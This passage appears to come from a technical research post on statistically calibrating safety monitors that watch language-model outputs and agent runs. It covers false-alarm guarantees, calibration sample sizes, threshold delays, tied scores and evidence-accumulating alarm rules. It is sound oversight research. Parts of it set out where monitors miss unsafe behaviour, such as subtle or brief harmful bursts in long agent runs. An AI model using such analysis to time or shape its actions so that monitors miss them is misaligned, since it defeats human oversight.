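When ε is small, ln(1 − ε) is close to −ε, so the high-probability guarantee needs at least about ln(1/δ)/ε calibration outputs. CRC needs about 1/ε. The high-probability guarantee therefore needs about ln(1/δ) times as many, which is 2.3 times for δ = 10%, 4.6 for δ = 1% and 6.9 for δ = 0.1%. Reducing the tolerance adds far more to the requirement than reducing the failure probability by the same factor. At ε = δ = 10%, a developer needs 22 outputs. Reducing the failure probability δ to 1% raises that to 44, while reducing the tolerance ε to 1% instead raises it to 230. Large services need small tolerances because, on a million harmless conversations a day, a false alarm rate of 1% means 10,000 interruptions, and even 0.1% means 1,000.

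Below the minimum, both rules place λ under every possible score. The monitor then never raises an alarm, so its false alarm rate is zero and the guarantee holds trivially. Sadhuka and colleagues build this case into their algorithm, which returns an infinite threshold when there are too few successful runs (on their scale, high values are suspicious). Uddin, Khider and Bauer (2026), in *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, do the same for a program that sends easy inputs to a simple model and the rest to an expensive one. If no threshold passes the exact binomial bound, the simple model gets no inputs. They also show that with no bad cases among 300 and δ = 10%, the bound is 0.76%, which is low enough for a tolerance of 1%.

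The simple Hoeffding bound requires far more data than the exact bound because its margin does not shrink when false alarms are rare. Setting the margin, √(ln(1/δ)/2n), equal to ε gives n = ln(1/δ)/(2ε²). This is ten times as many outputs as the exact bound requires at a tolerance of 5%, and 500 times as many at 0.1%.

The other bounds need far fewer outputs. The Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, which Schirmer and colleagues used, has the same minimum as the exact bound, because its sharper version of Hoeffding's limit equals (1 − ε)ⁿ when no outputs are flagged. The empirical Bernstein bound needs 141 outputs at a tolerance of 5% and 701 at 1%, about three times the exact bound's minimum.

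### What a minimal calibration set delivers

With 19 safe outputs, the minimum for a tolerance of 5%, CRC sets λ at the smallest score, and the false alarm rate averages exactly 5% across calibrations. The rate in a single deployment varies widely. It lies between 0.3% and 14.6% in nine out of ten calibrations, and exceeds 5% in 38% of them. In *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in engineering uses of conformal prediction, where engineers might want a separate error estimate for each part of an aircraft but have only a few data points for some parts. They propose a guarantee about the single predictor instead, which is the same change as going from CRC to UCB.

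The exact UCB rule is conservative when it uses the minimum number of calibration examples, n. Its average false alarm rate is then 1/(n + 1), or roughly ε/ln(1/δ), which is 43% of the tolerance ε for δ = 10% and 22% for δ = 1%.

Adding a few outputs to a minimal set can make this worse. At ε = 5% and δ = 10%, the exact rule allows no flagged outputs from n = 45 to n = 76, one from 77, two from 105 and three from 132. Between 45 and 76, each additional output can only lower the smallest score, so the average false alarm rate falls from 2.2% to 1.3%. It rises to 2.6% with the 77th output. A developer with 76 safe outputs would do better to label one more, or even to discard 31 at random before looking at the scores. CRC's allowance also rises in steps, but more often, with one more flagged output allowed for every 20 added.

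### How unused tolerance shrinks

With CRC, the unused part of the tolerance ε is less than 1/(n + 1). *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) also notes this for a robot monitor. To be sure of leaving at most a fraction r of the tolerance unused, a developer therefore needs at least 1/(rε) − 1 safe outputs.

For the high-probability guarantee, the unused part is close to z√(ε(1 − ε)/n), where z is the normal quantile for δ (1.28 for δ = 10%). Requiring this to be at most rε and solving for n gives

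n ≈ z²(1 − ε) / (r²ε)

| Tolerance ε | CRC, at most a tenth unused | UCB, at most a fifth unused | UCB, at most a tenth unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99 | 370 | 1,500 |
| 5% | 199 | 780 | 3,100 |
| 1% | 999 | 4,100 | 16,000 |
| 0.1% | 9,999 | 41,000 | 164,000 |

The UCB columns assume δ = 10%. They are easier to remember in terms of nε, the number of false alarms that a monitor running exactly at its tolerance would raise on the calibration set. Whatever the tolerance, nε has to be about 160 to leave only a tenth of it unused, and about 40 to leave a fifth unused. The useful calibration examples are harmless outputs that look bad, and at a tolerance of 0.1% only one safe output in a thousand is one of them.

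Raising confidence by cutting δ from 10% to 1% multiplies n by 3.3 here, compared with 2 for the minimum. A tenfold cut in ε still requires at least ten times as much data.

### The cost of splitting the tolerance

Some monitors use a high-probability threshold to obtain an average guarantee. To keep the average false alarm rate under a target ε, Sadhuka and colleagues calibrate in their experiments at a tolerance of 0.9ε with a failure probability of 0.1ε, which add up to ε. With a target of 5%, the tolerance is 4.5% and the failure probability is 0.5%, so the minimum rises to 116 successful runs. CRC needs 19 for the same average guarantee. With a target of 1%, their method needs 765 and CRC needs 99.

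The split is more cautious than necessary. Under the Beta distribution given earlier, the exact UCB threshold at ε = 5% and δ = 10% already satisfies the average guarantee and needs only 45 runs.

Their method also uses half of the calibration data to train the statistic it monitors and the other half to set the threshold. They tried calibration sets of different sizes on competition mathematics problems, which their agent solved 57% of the time. The smallest set had 100 labeled solutions, which left about 28 correct ones for the threshold. By the formula, such a monitor cannot raise any alarm if the target false alarm rate is below about 15%. Consistent with this, the monitor became more cautious when both the calibration set and the target were very small. Otherwise the size of the set made little difference to the false alarm rate or to power, and they conclude that a few hundred labeled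 runs are sufficient. That is fair for the fairly loose targets at which they report most of their results, but a few hundred runs would not be enough for a target of 1%.

### Only safe outputs count

In all these formulas n is the number of safe outputs, so the number of outputs a developer must label depends on how often the monitored model produces safe ones. In the mathematics experiment by Schirmer and colleagues, where correct solutions count as safe, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral-7B 26%. To reach the minimum of 230 safe outputs for ε = 1% and δ = 10%, a developer would have to label about 256 solutions by Haiku or 885 by Mistral. This hardly matters for most deployed chatbots, because nearly all of their outputs are safe. For developers who want to limit missed detections, the shortage is of unsafe outputs.

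Each separate threshold needs its own calibration examples. A company that wants its 1% limit to hold in each of twelve languages needs at least 230 safe outputs per language, or 2,760 in total, before its monitor can raise any alarms.

### Labeling the outputs that matter

Running the verifier on an output takes little effort compared with having an expert decide whether the output was safe, so a developer can often score far more outputs than anyone will label. Most of the missing labels would not have changed the threshold.

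Suppose a developer has scored 1,000 outputs and knows that at least 900 are safe, but not which ones. For ε = 1% and δ = 10%, the exact rule with n = 900 allows four safe outputs to be flagged. A reviewer can start with the lowest-scoring output and work upward until they find five safe ones, then set λ to the fifth one's lowest score. Since at most 100 outputs are unsafe, the reviewer reads at most 105. If at least 900 outputs are in fact safe, the guarantee is the same as if all 1,000 had labels. If more than 900 are safe, the guarantee still holds, but the threshold is more cautious than necessary. The developer needs evidence for the figure of 900, such as a random sample of labels, which requires more labelling and uses up a small part of δ.

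*Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro, 2024) gives a more general method for data that arrive one at a time. A labeling policy determines whether to obtain the true label of each new example, and keeps the expected share of labeled examples under a budget. A labeled example that had a one-in-five chance of being chosen has to count five times, or the estimate would be biased toward the kinds of examples the policy selects most often. The guarantee holds at all times simultaneously, so a developer can watch the threshold improve and stop when it is good enough. On simulated and real data, the paper's policies achieved more with fewer labels than naive strategies.

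### Letting a model supply the labels

Another way to save labels is to have a model guess them. The obvious procedure, which treats the guesses as real, is invalid. Einbinder, Ringel and Romano (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference*, tried it on an image classifier, and it failed to meet the error limit. Their own method corrects the guesses with a small set of true labels:

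estimated error = (average guessed loss on N unlabeled examples) + (average of true loss minus guessed loss on n labeled examples)

The correction makes the estimate unbiased however bad the guesses are. The estimate's variance has two parts. One shrinks as the number of unlabeled examples, N, grows, and almost vanishes when they are plentiful. The other shrinks as the number of labeled examples, n, grows, and is small when the guessed losses are close to the true ones. The labeled, unlabeled and future examples must all be independent draws from the same distribution.

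Applying this to false alarms requires a small change, because the false alarm rate is calculated only over safe outputs and nobody knows which unlabeled outputs are safe. The developer can give each flagged safe output the value 1 − ε, each other safe output −ε, and each unsafe output 0. The average of these values over all outputs is zero or less exactly when the false alarm rate is at most ε.

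Einbinder and colleagues tested two versions with finite-sample guarantees. One uses a betting bound and works for any loss. The other works only for yes/no losses and applies the exact binomial bound twice, to the guesses and to the correction, with δ divided between them. They used 130 labeled images, an error limit of 15% and δ = 10%, with guesses from a classifier that is right about 81% of the time. The yes/no version came closer to the limit than calibration on the labels alone, while the betting version was more cautious. With larger labeled sets, the betting version tended to be the best. A third version, based on the normal approximation, came closer still with 130 labels, but it exceeded the limit in 18% of trials, more than the 10% that δ allows.

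Their second experiment resembles monitoring more closely. A language model reads a film review and stops as soon as it can tell whether the review is favorable, and the method limits how much accuracy is lost by stopping early. With 300 labeled reviews and 50,000 unlabeled ones, the yes/no version stopped earlier than the labels-only method at most points in the text, while the betting version did not stop early at all. With 4,000 labels, the betting version beat the labels-only method and the yes/no version lost its advantage. These gains in tightness at a fixed number of labels do not translate directly into a number of labels saved.

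The yes/no version also needs a minimum number of labeled examples, even if the guesses agree with the true labels on all n of them. In that case, the upper bound on the correction is still 1 − δ₂^(1/n), where δ₂ is the part of δ set aside for the correction. With δ₂ = 9% and a tolerance of 1%, n must be at least 240, slightly more than the 230 that the ordinary method needs. Guessed labels can reduce unused tolerance once there is enough data, but here they don't help a developer who has fewer labeled examples than the minimum.

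Small tolerances cause a second problem. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) works out the variance when a language model acts as the judge. If the judge is right with probability q whatever the true answer, the part that depends on m human labels is

((1 − q) − (p − θ)²) / m

where θ is the true rate of the event and p is the rate that the judge reports. Human labels alone have a variance of θ(1 − θ)/m. Take a judge that is right 99% of the time. For an event with a rate of 10%, it reduces the number of human labels needed about ninefold. At 1% it saves nothing, because its mistakes are as common as the event. At 0.1% it makes the estimate about ten times as variable.

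A monitor is in a better position than these numbers suggest, because the verifier's scores already show which outputs a threshold would flag, and the judge's mistakes matter mainly on those. But flagged outputs that turn out to be safe are borderline almost by definition, and a judge that is 99% accurate overall may be much less accurate on them. Before relying on guessed labels, a developer should measure the judge's accuracy on low-scoring outputs.

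### Synthetic calibration data

A developer could also have a language model write harmless conversations and add them to the calibration set, but these may not resemble real traffic. *General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (Bashari, Lee and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by running the calibration three times: on the real data at the tolerance ε, on the real data at a looser tolerance ε + η, and on the real and synthetic data together at ε. For a monitor with a fixed threshold, the developer uses the threshold from the pooled data unless it lies outside the range between the two thresholds from real data, in which case the developer uses the nearer end of that range.

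The error rate can never exceed ε + η, however poor the synthetic data are, and the monitor is never more cautious than it would be with real data alone. If the synthetic data are good, the rate can approach ε. The term η, which Bashari and colleagues call an admission cost, determines how much the synthetic data can help, because the looser threshold still has to come from real outputs. With ε = η = 1%, CRC needs 49 real safe outputs before the monitor can raise an alarm, compared with 99 without synthetic data, but the worst-case error rate doubles to 2%. Doubling the tolerance to 2% without synthetic data would also lower the minimum to 49, but the synthetic data add a chance that the actual rate stays near 1%.

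One of their examples shows the benefit and drawback of adding synthetic data. The task was to decide which parts of a protein structure predicted by AlphaFold to trust, with a target error of at most 5% and a worst-case limit of 10%. With real data only, conformal risk control rejected the whole structure of one test protein. With synthetic data, it rejected 85.6% of the structure, but the error was about 7%, above the target but within the worst-case limit.

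### Extrapolating the tail of the scores

The methods so far assume nothing about the shape of the score distribution, so they cannot determine the false alarm rate of a threshold below the smallest calibration score. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025) adds an assumption about the shape. It applies the method to flood forecasting, where a regulator may want an interval with a failure rate below 1/n, where n is the number of available observations. Ordinary conformal prediction then returns an infinitely wide interval, which is equivalent to a monitor that never alarms.

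They rely on a result from extreme value theory. For a wide class of distributions, the values beyond a high cutoff u approximately follow a *generalized Pareto distribution*, which has a scale σ and a shape ξ. For a monitor, the developer would first reverse the scores, so that high values are suspicious, and take the m highest of the n safe outputs. After fitting σ and ξ to these, the estimated threshold for a tolerance ε is

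u + (σ/ξ) · ((m/(nε))^ξ − 1)

With n = 200, m = 20 and ε = 0.1%, the fraction m/(nε) is 100. The threshold then lies 4.6σ beyond the cutoff if ξ is 0 (using the formula's limit), 7.6σ if ξ is 0.2, and 3.0σ if ξ is −0.2. Twenty values determine ξ only to within about ±0.2, so it is hard to tell from the data which of these cases applies.

Pasche and colleagues therefore advise using the cautious end of a confidence interval rather than the estimate itself, and prove that the average guarantee holds if the interval is correct. For a tolerance of 0.1%, the developer could use the 99.95% upper confidence limit for the value that 0.05% of safe outputs exceed. But the interval also depends on the fitted distribution. Pasche and colleagues compare several ways of computing it and find that the bootstrap, which refits the distribution to resampled data, is sometimes not cautious enough. *Extrapolation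 in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) describes the guarantee as asymptotic and dependent on certain assumptions. In simulations and on river data, the method gave finite intervals with better coverage than the standard method, but these results are not evidence about verifier scores.

Extrapolation may work less well for verifier scores than for river levels. Some verifiers are language models that write down a probability such as 0.05, and a few round numbers have no smooth tail to fit. The lowest-scoring safe outputs may also differ in kind from the rest. If one conversation in 500 is a staff training session about phishing, a sample of 200 will contain none about two times in three, and nobody can tell from the other conversations how low those sessions score. A developer who needs a tolerance of 0.1% and has 200 safe outputs can use extrapolation to choose a provisional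 threshold while collecting the 999 or 2,302 needed for a guarantee without extrapolation.

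## How a stricter threshold delays the alarm

Lowering the tolerance, lowering the failure probability or using a smaller calibration set usually delays the alarm, because each reduces the share of safe calibration outputs that the threshold λ may flag. This requires a lower λ, so the scores of an unsafe output take longer to fall below it, if they ever do.

In the earlier example with 100 safe outputs, CRC set λ at 0.58 and the exact UCB rule set it at 0.29. The phishing conversation is in the middle row of the table below, and the other two rows are also invented unsafe conversations.

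| Conversation | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Alarm, λ = 0.58 | Alarm, λ = 0.29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | turn 3 | turn 3 |
| Gradual | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.07 | turn 3 | turn 4 |
| Borderline | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.47 | turn 3 | never |

With the higher threshold, the monitor stops all three conversations at turn 3. With the lower threshold, it still stops the abrupt conversation at turn 3, but it stops the gradual one at turn 4 and never stops the borderline one. The extra delay is the number of turns for which a conversation's lowest score so far lies between the two thresholds.

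The lowest-scoring safe outputs determine those thresholds. If nearly all unsafe outputs soon score far below even these, a developer can tighten the guarantee with almost no added delay. If many unsafe outputs score about as low as the lowest few percent of safe ones, a small change in λ changes the delay a lot.

Common measures of a verifier's quality reveal little about this overlap. The usual one is AUROC, the chance that a random unsafe output looks more suspicious than a random safe one. Gao reports a monitor with an AUROC of 0.957 that detected 74% of the target cases at a false alarm budget of 10% and 64% at 5%. If both classes had bell-shaped scores with equal spread, the same AUROC would correspond to detection rates of about 87% and 78%. The real scores overlapped more in the tail, where the threshold has to be, than one would expect from the AUROC.

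Training the verifier for the task can reduce the overlap. Schirmer and colleagues' monitor caught nearly all the unsafe outputs in a dataset of harmful answers when it used a verifier trained on that dataset to detect harm token by token. It caught fewer than 80% in red-teaming conversations, where it used the general-purpose Llama Guard.

### A model with 20 steps

A simple model shows how large the delay can be. Suppose every output has 20 steps, and the verifier gives each step a danger score. The scores are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and their mean is 0 in safe outputs and 1.5 in unsafe ones. The monitor raises an alarm at the first score above a threshold c, so a stricter threshold means a higher c.

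If Φ is the standard normal distribution function, a safe output avoids a false alarm with probability Φ(c)²⁰. For a false alarm rate r, the cut-off therefore has to satisfy

1 − Φ(c)²⁰ = r

Each step of an unsafe output raises an alarm with probability

p = 1 − Φ(c − 1.5)

If the output never ended, the mean wait for an alarm would be 1/p steps.

The table uses each calibration rule's mean false alarm rate, (k + 1)/(n + 1), where k is the number of calibration outputs the rule may flag. For UCB, the table uses the exact binomial rule.

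| Rule | n | k | Mean false alarm rate | c | p | Mean wait, steps | Caught within 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRC, ε = 10% | 100 | 9 | 9.9% | 2.56 | 14.4% | 6.9 | 96% |
| UCB, ε = 10%, δ = 10% | 1,000 | 87 | 8.8% | 2.61 | 13.5% | 7.4 | 94% |
| UCB, ε = 10%, δ = 10% | 100 | 5 | 5.9% | 2.74 | 10.7% | 9.3 | 90% |
| UCB, ε = 10%, δ = 10% | 22 | 0 | 4.3% | 2.85 | 8.9% | 11.2 | 85% |
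| UCB, ε = 10%, δ = 1% | 100 | 3 | 4.0% | 2.88 | 8.5% | 11.8 | 83% |
| CRC, ε = 1% | 230 | 1 | 0.87% | 3.33 | 3.4% | 30 | 50% |
| UCB, ε = 1%, δ = 10% | 230 | 0 | 0.43% | 3.52 | 2.2% | 46 | 36% |

With 100 safe outputs and a tolerance of 10%, moving from CRC to UCB adds 2.4 steps to the wait. With 1,000 outputs, it adds only half a step, because the UCB rule then uses most of its tolerance. Reducing δ to 1% with 100 outputs adds another 2.5 steps. The tolerance has a much larger effect than any of these changes. At a tolerance of 1%, the mean wait under either rule is longer than the output, so the monitor misses at least half of the unsafe outputs.

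The table gives waits for a monitor whose false alarm rate equals the mean. For CRC with 100 outputs, the rate usually falls between 5.5% and 15%, which correspond to waits of 9.8 and 5.5 steps respectively. Averaging over all possible calibration sets would give longer waits, because an unusually strict threshold lengthens the wait by more than an unusually loose one shortens it. The effect is greatest when k is 0 and the threshold depends on a single calibration output. In the last row, the average would be more than double the wait shown.

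The distance between the two means determines how much a stricter tolerance delays the alarm. The next table compares exact false alarm rates of 10% and 1% in 20-step outputs.

| Mean score of unsafe steps | Wait at 10% | Wait at 1% | Caught at 10% | Caught at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 17 | 91 | 71% | 20% |
| 1.5 | 6.9 | 27 | 96% | 53% |
| 2.0 | 3.5 | 10 | over 99% | 88% |
| 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.6 | over 99% | over 99% |

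When the mean is 3, cutting false alarms tenfold delays the alarm by about one step and loses almost no detections. When the mean is 1, the same cut makes the wait more than five times as long, and the monitor misses most of what it would otherwise have caught. Developers with the best verifiers can therefore adopt a strict guarantee most easily.

Real scores are not independent, so an unsafe output that looks harmless at step 5 will probably look harmless at step 6. In the extreme case, each output would have one score that never changes, and the monitor would raise the alarm at step 1 or never. With means of 0 and 1.5, it would then catch 59% of unsafe outputs at a false alarm rate of 10% and 20% at a rate of 1%. The stricter tolerance would cause more misses but no delay. Most real verifiers probably fall between this case and the independent one, so a stricter threshold causes both delays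 and misses.

### Longer outputs

Each extra step adds a chance of a false alarm, so longer outputs need a higher cut-off to keep the false-alarm rate for the whole output at the tolerance. In an example from *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026), texts are about 120 tokens long, so if at most 1% of clean texts may trigger an alarm, only about one token in ten thousand may do so.

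In the model, with a false alarm rate of exactly 10%:

| Steps in each output | False alarms per step | c | Mean wait, steps | Caught within 20 unsafe steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.53% | 2.56 | 6.9 | 96% |
| 200 | 0.053% | 3.28 | 26 | 54% |
| 2,000 | 0.0053% | 3.88 | 115 | 16% |

As a fraction of the output, the wait falls from 35% to 13% to 6%. This is reassuring when every step of an unsafe output is equally suspicious and the damage grows slowly, but an agent may work for hours and then do something harmful within a few minutes. If the suspicious part lasts 20 steps, a monitor calibrated for 200-step runs catches it about half the time, and one calibrated for 2,000-step runs catches it about one time in six.

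Mixing short and long outputs in one calibration set can also delay alarms in the short ones. Suppose half of the safe outputs have 20 steps and half have 200, and the developer sets a single cut-off for an overall false alarm rate of 10%. The rate will be 18% for the long outputs and only 2% for the short ones. In short unsafe outputs, the mean wait for an alarm then rises from 7 steps to 18, and the share the monitor catches falls from 96% to 68%. The guarantee still holds for the mixture, but the monitor is much slower in short conversations than the tolerance suggests. Calibrating the two groups separately would fix this, given enough safe outputs in each.

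Response length can also make a monitor look better than it is. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) study language models that repeat themselves in a loop until they reach a limit of 4,096 tokens. Most healthy responses end sooner. As a baseline, they calculated how often a monitor would catch the loops if it ignored the text and flagged tokens at random, with false alarms on 5% of healthy responses. For one model, this monitor would still flag 32% of looping responses, only because they are longer.

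### Scores that come in round numbers

When a language model writes its score as text and tends to use round numbers, many safe outputs share the same lowest score, so a threshold flags either all of them or none.

Suppose a judge scores outputs in tenths. Of 100 safe calibration outputs, two have a lowest score of 0.1, two have 0.2, twelve have 0.3 and the rest have higher scores. With λ = 0.3 the monitor flags the four outputs below 0.3, and with λ = 0.4 it flags sixteen. No threshold flags between five and fifteen. At a tolerance of 10%, CRC would permit up to nine flagged outputs and the exact UCB rule up to five, so both rules give λ = 0.3. The stronger guarantee adds no delay here because, with scores in tenths, the monitor already flags fewer safe outputs than either rule permits.

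More calibration data would not always let the developer use the full tolerance. If 4% of all safe outputs have a lowest score below 0.3 and another 12% have exactly 0.3, the false alarm rate can be 4% or 16% but nothing in between. A 10% tolerance then leaves six percentage points unused, and the monitor raises an alarm only when the judge gives a score of 0.2 or less.

In other cases the stronger guarantee lowers the threshold by a full step. If four outputs instead of two had a lowest score of 0.2, λ = 0.3 would flag six outputs. CRC would still allow that threshold, but the UCB rule would require λ = 0.2, which flags only two.

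Ties like these probably explain why, in the HotpotQA experiment by Sadhuka and colleagues, the threshold calibrated on raw scores gave a false alarm rate of only 12%, against a target of 40%. The verifier, Claude Haiku 3.5, wrote a probability between 0 and 1 after each tool call. Their own method applied the same kind of threshold rule to a statistic computed from all the scores so far, and its false alarm rate was 31%. Weak raw scores alone cannot explain the gap, because calibration corrects for them when there are no ties. The raw-score monitor also took longer to stop a failing run, averaging 4.3 steps compared with 3.2 for their method, though part of that difference arises because their method also uses earlier scores. Their algorithm breaks ties between calibration runs at random, but this only reorders equal scores and does not change the threshold.

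*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) collected ten ratings of each response from several language-model judges and found that the ratings were concentrated near the top of the scale, with frequent ties. Simple formulas can also produce ties at the suspicious end of the scale. De Negri and colleagues tested a rule that measures how many of the most recent tokens repeat earlier ones. With a short window, enough healthy responses reached the maximum score to push the calibrated threshold to the top of the scale, and the monitor flagged almost nothing.

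A developer who can see the judge's internal probabilities can calculate a finer score from them. *TrustJudge* (2025) proves that two different sets of probabilities can produce the same single answer, while a score based on the whole distribution distinguishes them. For example, a judge might give 0.3 a probability of 55% in two conversations, with the remaining 45% on 0.2 in one and on 0.9 in the other. The most likely value is 0.3 in both, but the averages are 0.26 and 0.57, so a threshold can separate the two conversations.

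If only the written answer is available, the developer can break ties at random. *Conformal prediction with local weights* (2023) explains that when the data are exchangeable, standard conformal methods are too cautious only because of rounding and ties. In their textbook, Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a randomised comparison that removes both and meets the target exactly. A monitor could do this by drawing one small random number per output and adding it to all of that output's scores, both in calibration and in use. In the first example above, CRC could then flag the four outputs below 0.3 and five of the twelve at 0.3. The monitor would use nearly all of its tolerance and stop some unsafe outputs earlier. However, it might interrupt one user and not another after identical conversations, which would be hard to justify to the interrupted user.

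### Averages that leave out the misses

Many papers report the average delay over only the unsafe outputs that the monitor caught. This average can hide most of the effect of a strict threshold, because the outputs that would have taken longest to catch are missed instead and are not counted.

In the 20-step model, tightening the false alarm rate from 10% to 1% raises the average delay among caught outputs from 6.0 steps to 9.3. This average excludes the unsafe outputs that the monitor misses, which rise from 4% to 47%. If every miss counts as 20 steps, the average delay across all unsafe outputs rises from 6.6 steps to 14.3.

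In this model, the average time to alarm among caught outputs cannot exceed 10.5 steps, however strict the cut-off. When alarms are very rare, they are about equally likely to come at any of the 20 steps, and the average of 1 to 20 is 10.5. A monitor that catches one unsafe output in a thousand would therefore appear only slightly slower than one that catches half of them. If each output's score never changes, the average stays at exactly one step even as a stricter cut-off reduces detection from 59% to 20%.

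The average detection delay can fall as the monitor gets worse, because missed attacks don't count toward the average. Suppose half of all attacks are blatant and half are subtle, and the monitor catches the blatant ones at step 2 and the subtle ones at step 15, for an average of 8.5. With a stricter threshold, it catches the blatant ones at step 3 and misses the subtle ones. The average drops to 3, although the monitor now misses half of all attacks and catches the rest one step later.

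Itkin found a large gap of this kind in real data. The detectors had to find where a model starts to state things its source documents don't support, with an average of one false alarm per 100 sound tokens. The best detectors reacted within 11 to 13 tokens when they caught the error, but they caught fewer than a third of the errors. When Itkin counted each miss as the number of tokens left in the text, the average delay was 56 to 66 tokens. For a simpler, linear detector, reducing false alarms from one per 50 tokens to one per 100 barely changed the delay among caught errors, from 30.7 tokens to 30.8, but the share of errors it caught fell from 35% to 31%.

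Comparisons between monitors have the same weakness. In the mathematics experiment, Schirmer and colleagues found that monitors that combine evidence over several steps caught more wrong solutions than a fixed threshold, but caught them later on average. Since the average covers only caught solutions, we cannot tell how much of the difference comes from slower alarms on the same solutions and how much from harder solutions that the fixed threshold missed.

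Counting misses as the full length removes this bias, but the result depends on how long the outputs happen to be, and it treats a miss as no worse than an alarm at the last step. Reporting the share of all unsafe outputs caught by each step avoids both problems. For the 20-step model, the figures are:

| False alarm rate | By step 1 | By step 5 | By step 10 | By step 15 | By step 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
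| 10% | 14% | 54% | 79% | 90% | 96% |
| 1% | 4% | 17% | 31% | 43% | 53% |

The last column is the monitor's power, so the table shows both delays and misses. A developer can also use it to check a particular deadline. If an agent typically sends its first email at step 6, the alarm has to come by step 5, and the stricter tolerance cuts the share of attacks stopped in time from 54% to 17%.

### Delay from the start and delay from the onset of harm

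So far, delay has meant the time from the start of the output to the alarm. If the harm begins partway through, a developer may care more about how much harmful material appears before the alarm.

Suppose a monitor checks two outputs of 20 steps each. The first is harmful from its first step, and the monitor stops it at step 5, after letting through four harmful steps. The second turns harmful at step 16, and the monitor stops it at step 17, after letting through only one. The second alarm came sooner after the harm began, but it seems much slower when delay is measured from the start of the output: 0.85 of the length, compared with 0.25 for the first.

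Measuring delay from the onset requires someone to mark where the harm begins, which takes more work than labelling the whole output. It also requires a decision about how to count alarms that come before the onset. Such an alarm may be a real warning, because a conversation can show signs of where it is heading before anything harmful appears, or it may be luck. In the model with 200-step outputs and a 10% false alarm rate, an output with 180 harmless steps before the harm has a 9% chance of an alarm during those steps, even if they contain no clue.

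Itkin counts an early alarm as a miss, so a detector can appear to catch more errors with a stricter threshold. One detector caught 19% of errors when the limit was one false alarm per 50 tokens and 32% when it was one per 200, probably because fewer alarms came too soon.

De Negri and colleagues gave credit for early alarms and compared them with the random reference. They marked the first token of each loop as its onset and trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. They set the threshold so that at most 10%, 5% or 1% of healthy responses in a validation set raised an alarm. The table gives the results for the simplest probe on each model. A negative number means the median first alarm came before the loop began.

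| Model | Median alarm at 10%, tokens from onset | At 5% | At 1% | Loops caught at 10% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | −253 | −172 | +38 | 100% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −368 | −137 | +250 | 100% | 97% |
| Mistral 7B | +57 | +108 | +300 | 99% | 89% |

With the stricter false-alarm budget of 1%, the monitor caught nearly the same share of loops in Apertus and Llama, but it detected them late instead of warning of them in advance. For Llama, the typical alarm came about 600 tokens later. Detection rates alone do not show this delay.

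The medians cover only the loops that the monitor caught, but it missed so few for Apertus and Llama that this makes little difference. Detection rates are high largely because a loop runs until the token limit, which gives even a slow monitor thousands of tokens in which to detect it. A harmful answer may end within 200 tokens, in which case an alarm delayed by 250 tokens would miss it.

These thresholds also include no allowance for sampling error. At the 1% budget, the probes in the table raised alarms on 1.2% to 1.5% of healthy test responses. A threshold with a high-probability guarantee would have to be stricter, so the alarms would come no earlier and probably somewhat later.

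## Alarm rules that accumulate evidence or vary with time

An alarm with a fixed threshold depends only on the latest score. In the borderline conversation above, the verifier gave 0.50, 0.45 and 0.47 in a row, and a threshold of 0.29 never raised an alarm. Three scores near 0.5 in a row may be rare in safe conversations, even though a single one may be common. A rule that accumulates evidence across scores could therefore stop this conversation without causing more false alarms. Another rule could judge each score by itself but use a different threshold at each step, since a score that is ordinary late in a safe output may be unusual at the start.

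### Adding up the evidence

The *likelihood ratio* after step t compares how probable the scores so far are in unsafe outputs and in safe ones:

M_t = p_unsafe(s₁, …, s_t) / p_safe(s₁, …, s_t)

M starts at 1, and each new score multiplies it by a factor. Suppose a verifier returns either "fine" or "doubtful" after each step, independently of earlier steps. It returns "doubtful" at 20% of the steps in safe outputs and 60% of the steps in unsafe ones. Each "doubtful" then multiplies M by 0.6/0.2 = 3, and each "fine" multiplies it by 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. If the verdicts are doubtful, doubtful, fine and doubtful, M goes from 1 to 3, 9, 4.5 and then 13.5.

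In a safe output the average factor is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1, so M behaves like the wealth of a gambler in a fair game, as in the betting bounds described earlier. By *Ville's inequality* (1939), a gambler who starts with 1 has a chance of at most ε of ever reaching 1/ε. This is because a gambler who quits on reaching 1/ε leaves with at most 1 on average. A monitor that raises an alarm when M_t reaches 1/ε therefore has a false alarm rate of at most ε. With ε = 10% the threshold is 10, and the example above triggers an alarm at the fourth step.

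The level 1/ε is the same at every step and for outputs of any length, and it requires no calibration set if the two distributions are known. The same argument works for any *e-process*, a nonnegative running measure of evidence whose average over safe outputs is at most 1 under any stopping rule.

### A delay that grows with the logarithm

Taking logarithms turns the product of factors into a sum. If the scores are independent and follow one distribution throughout an unsafe output, ln M_t rises by the same average amount at each step:

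D = average of ln(p_unsafe(s)/p_safe(s)) over unsafe outputs

This is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the two score distributions. After an average wait of E[τ] steps, the average total is D × E[τ], a result known as Wald's identity. The alarm comes when the total reaches ln(1/ε), so

E[τ] ≈ ln(1/ε) / D

In the earlier 20-step model, where unsafe steps score 1.5 standard deviations higher than safe ones, a danger score x adds 1.5x − 1.125 to ln M. Each unsafe output therefore adds D = 1.125 on average. The formula gives a wait of about 2 steps for ε = 10% and 4 steps for ε = 1%. The actual waits are 3.1 and 5.2 steps, about one step longer, because ln M usually jumps past the alarm level.

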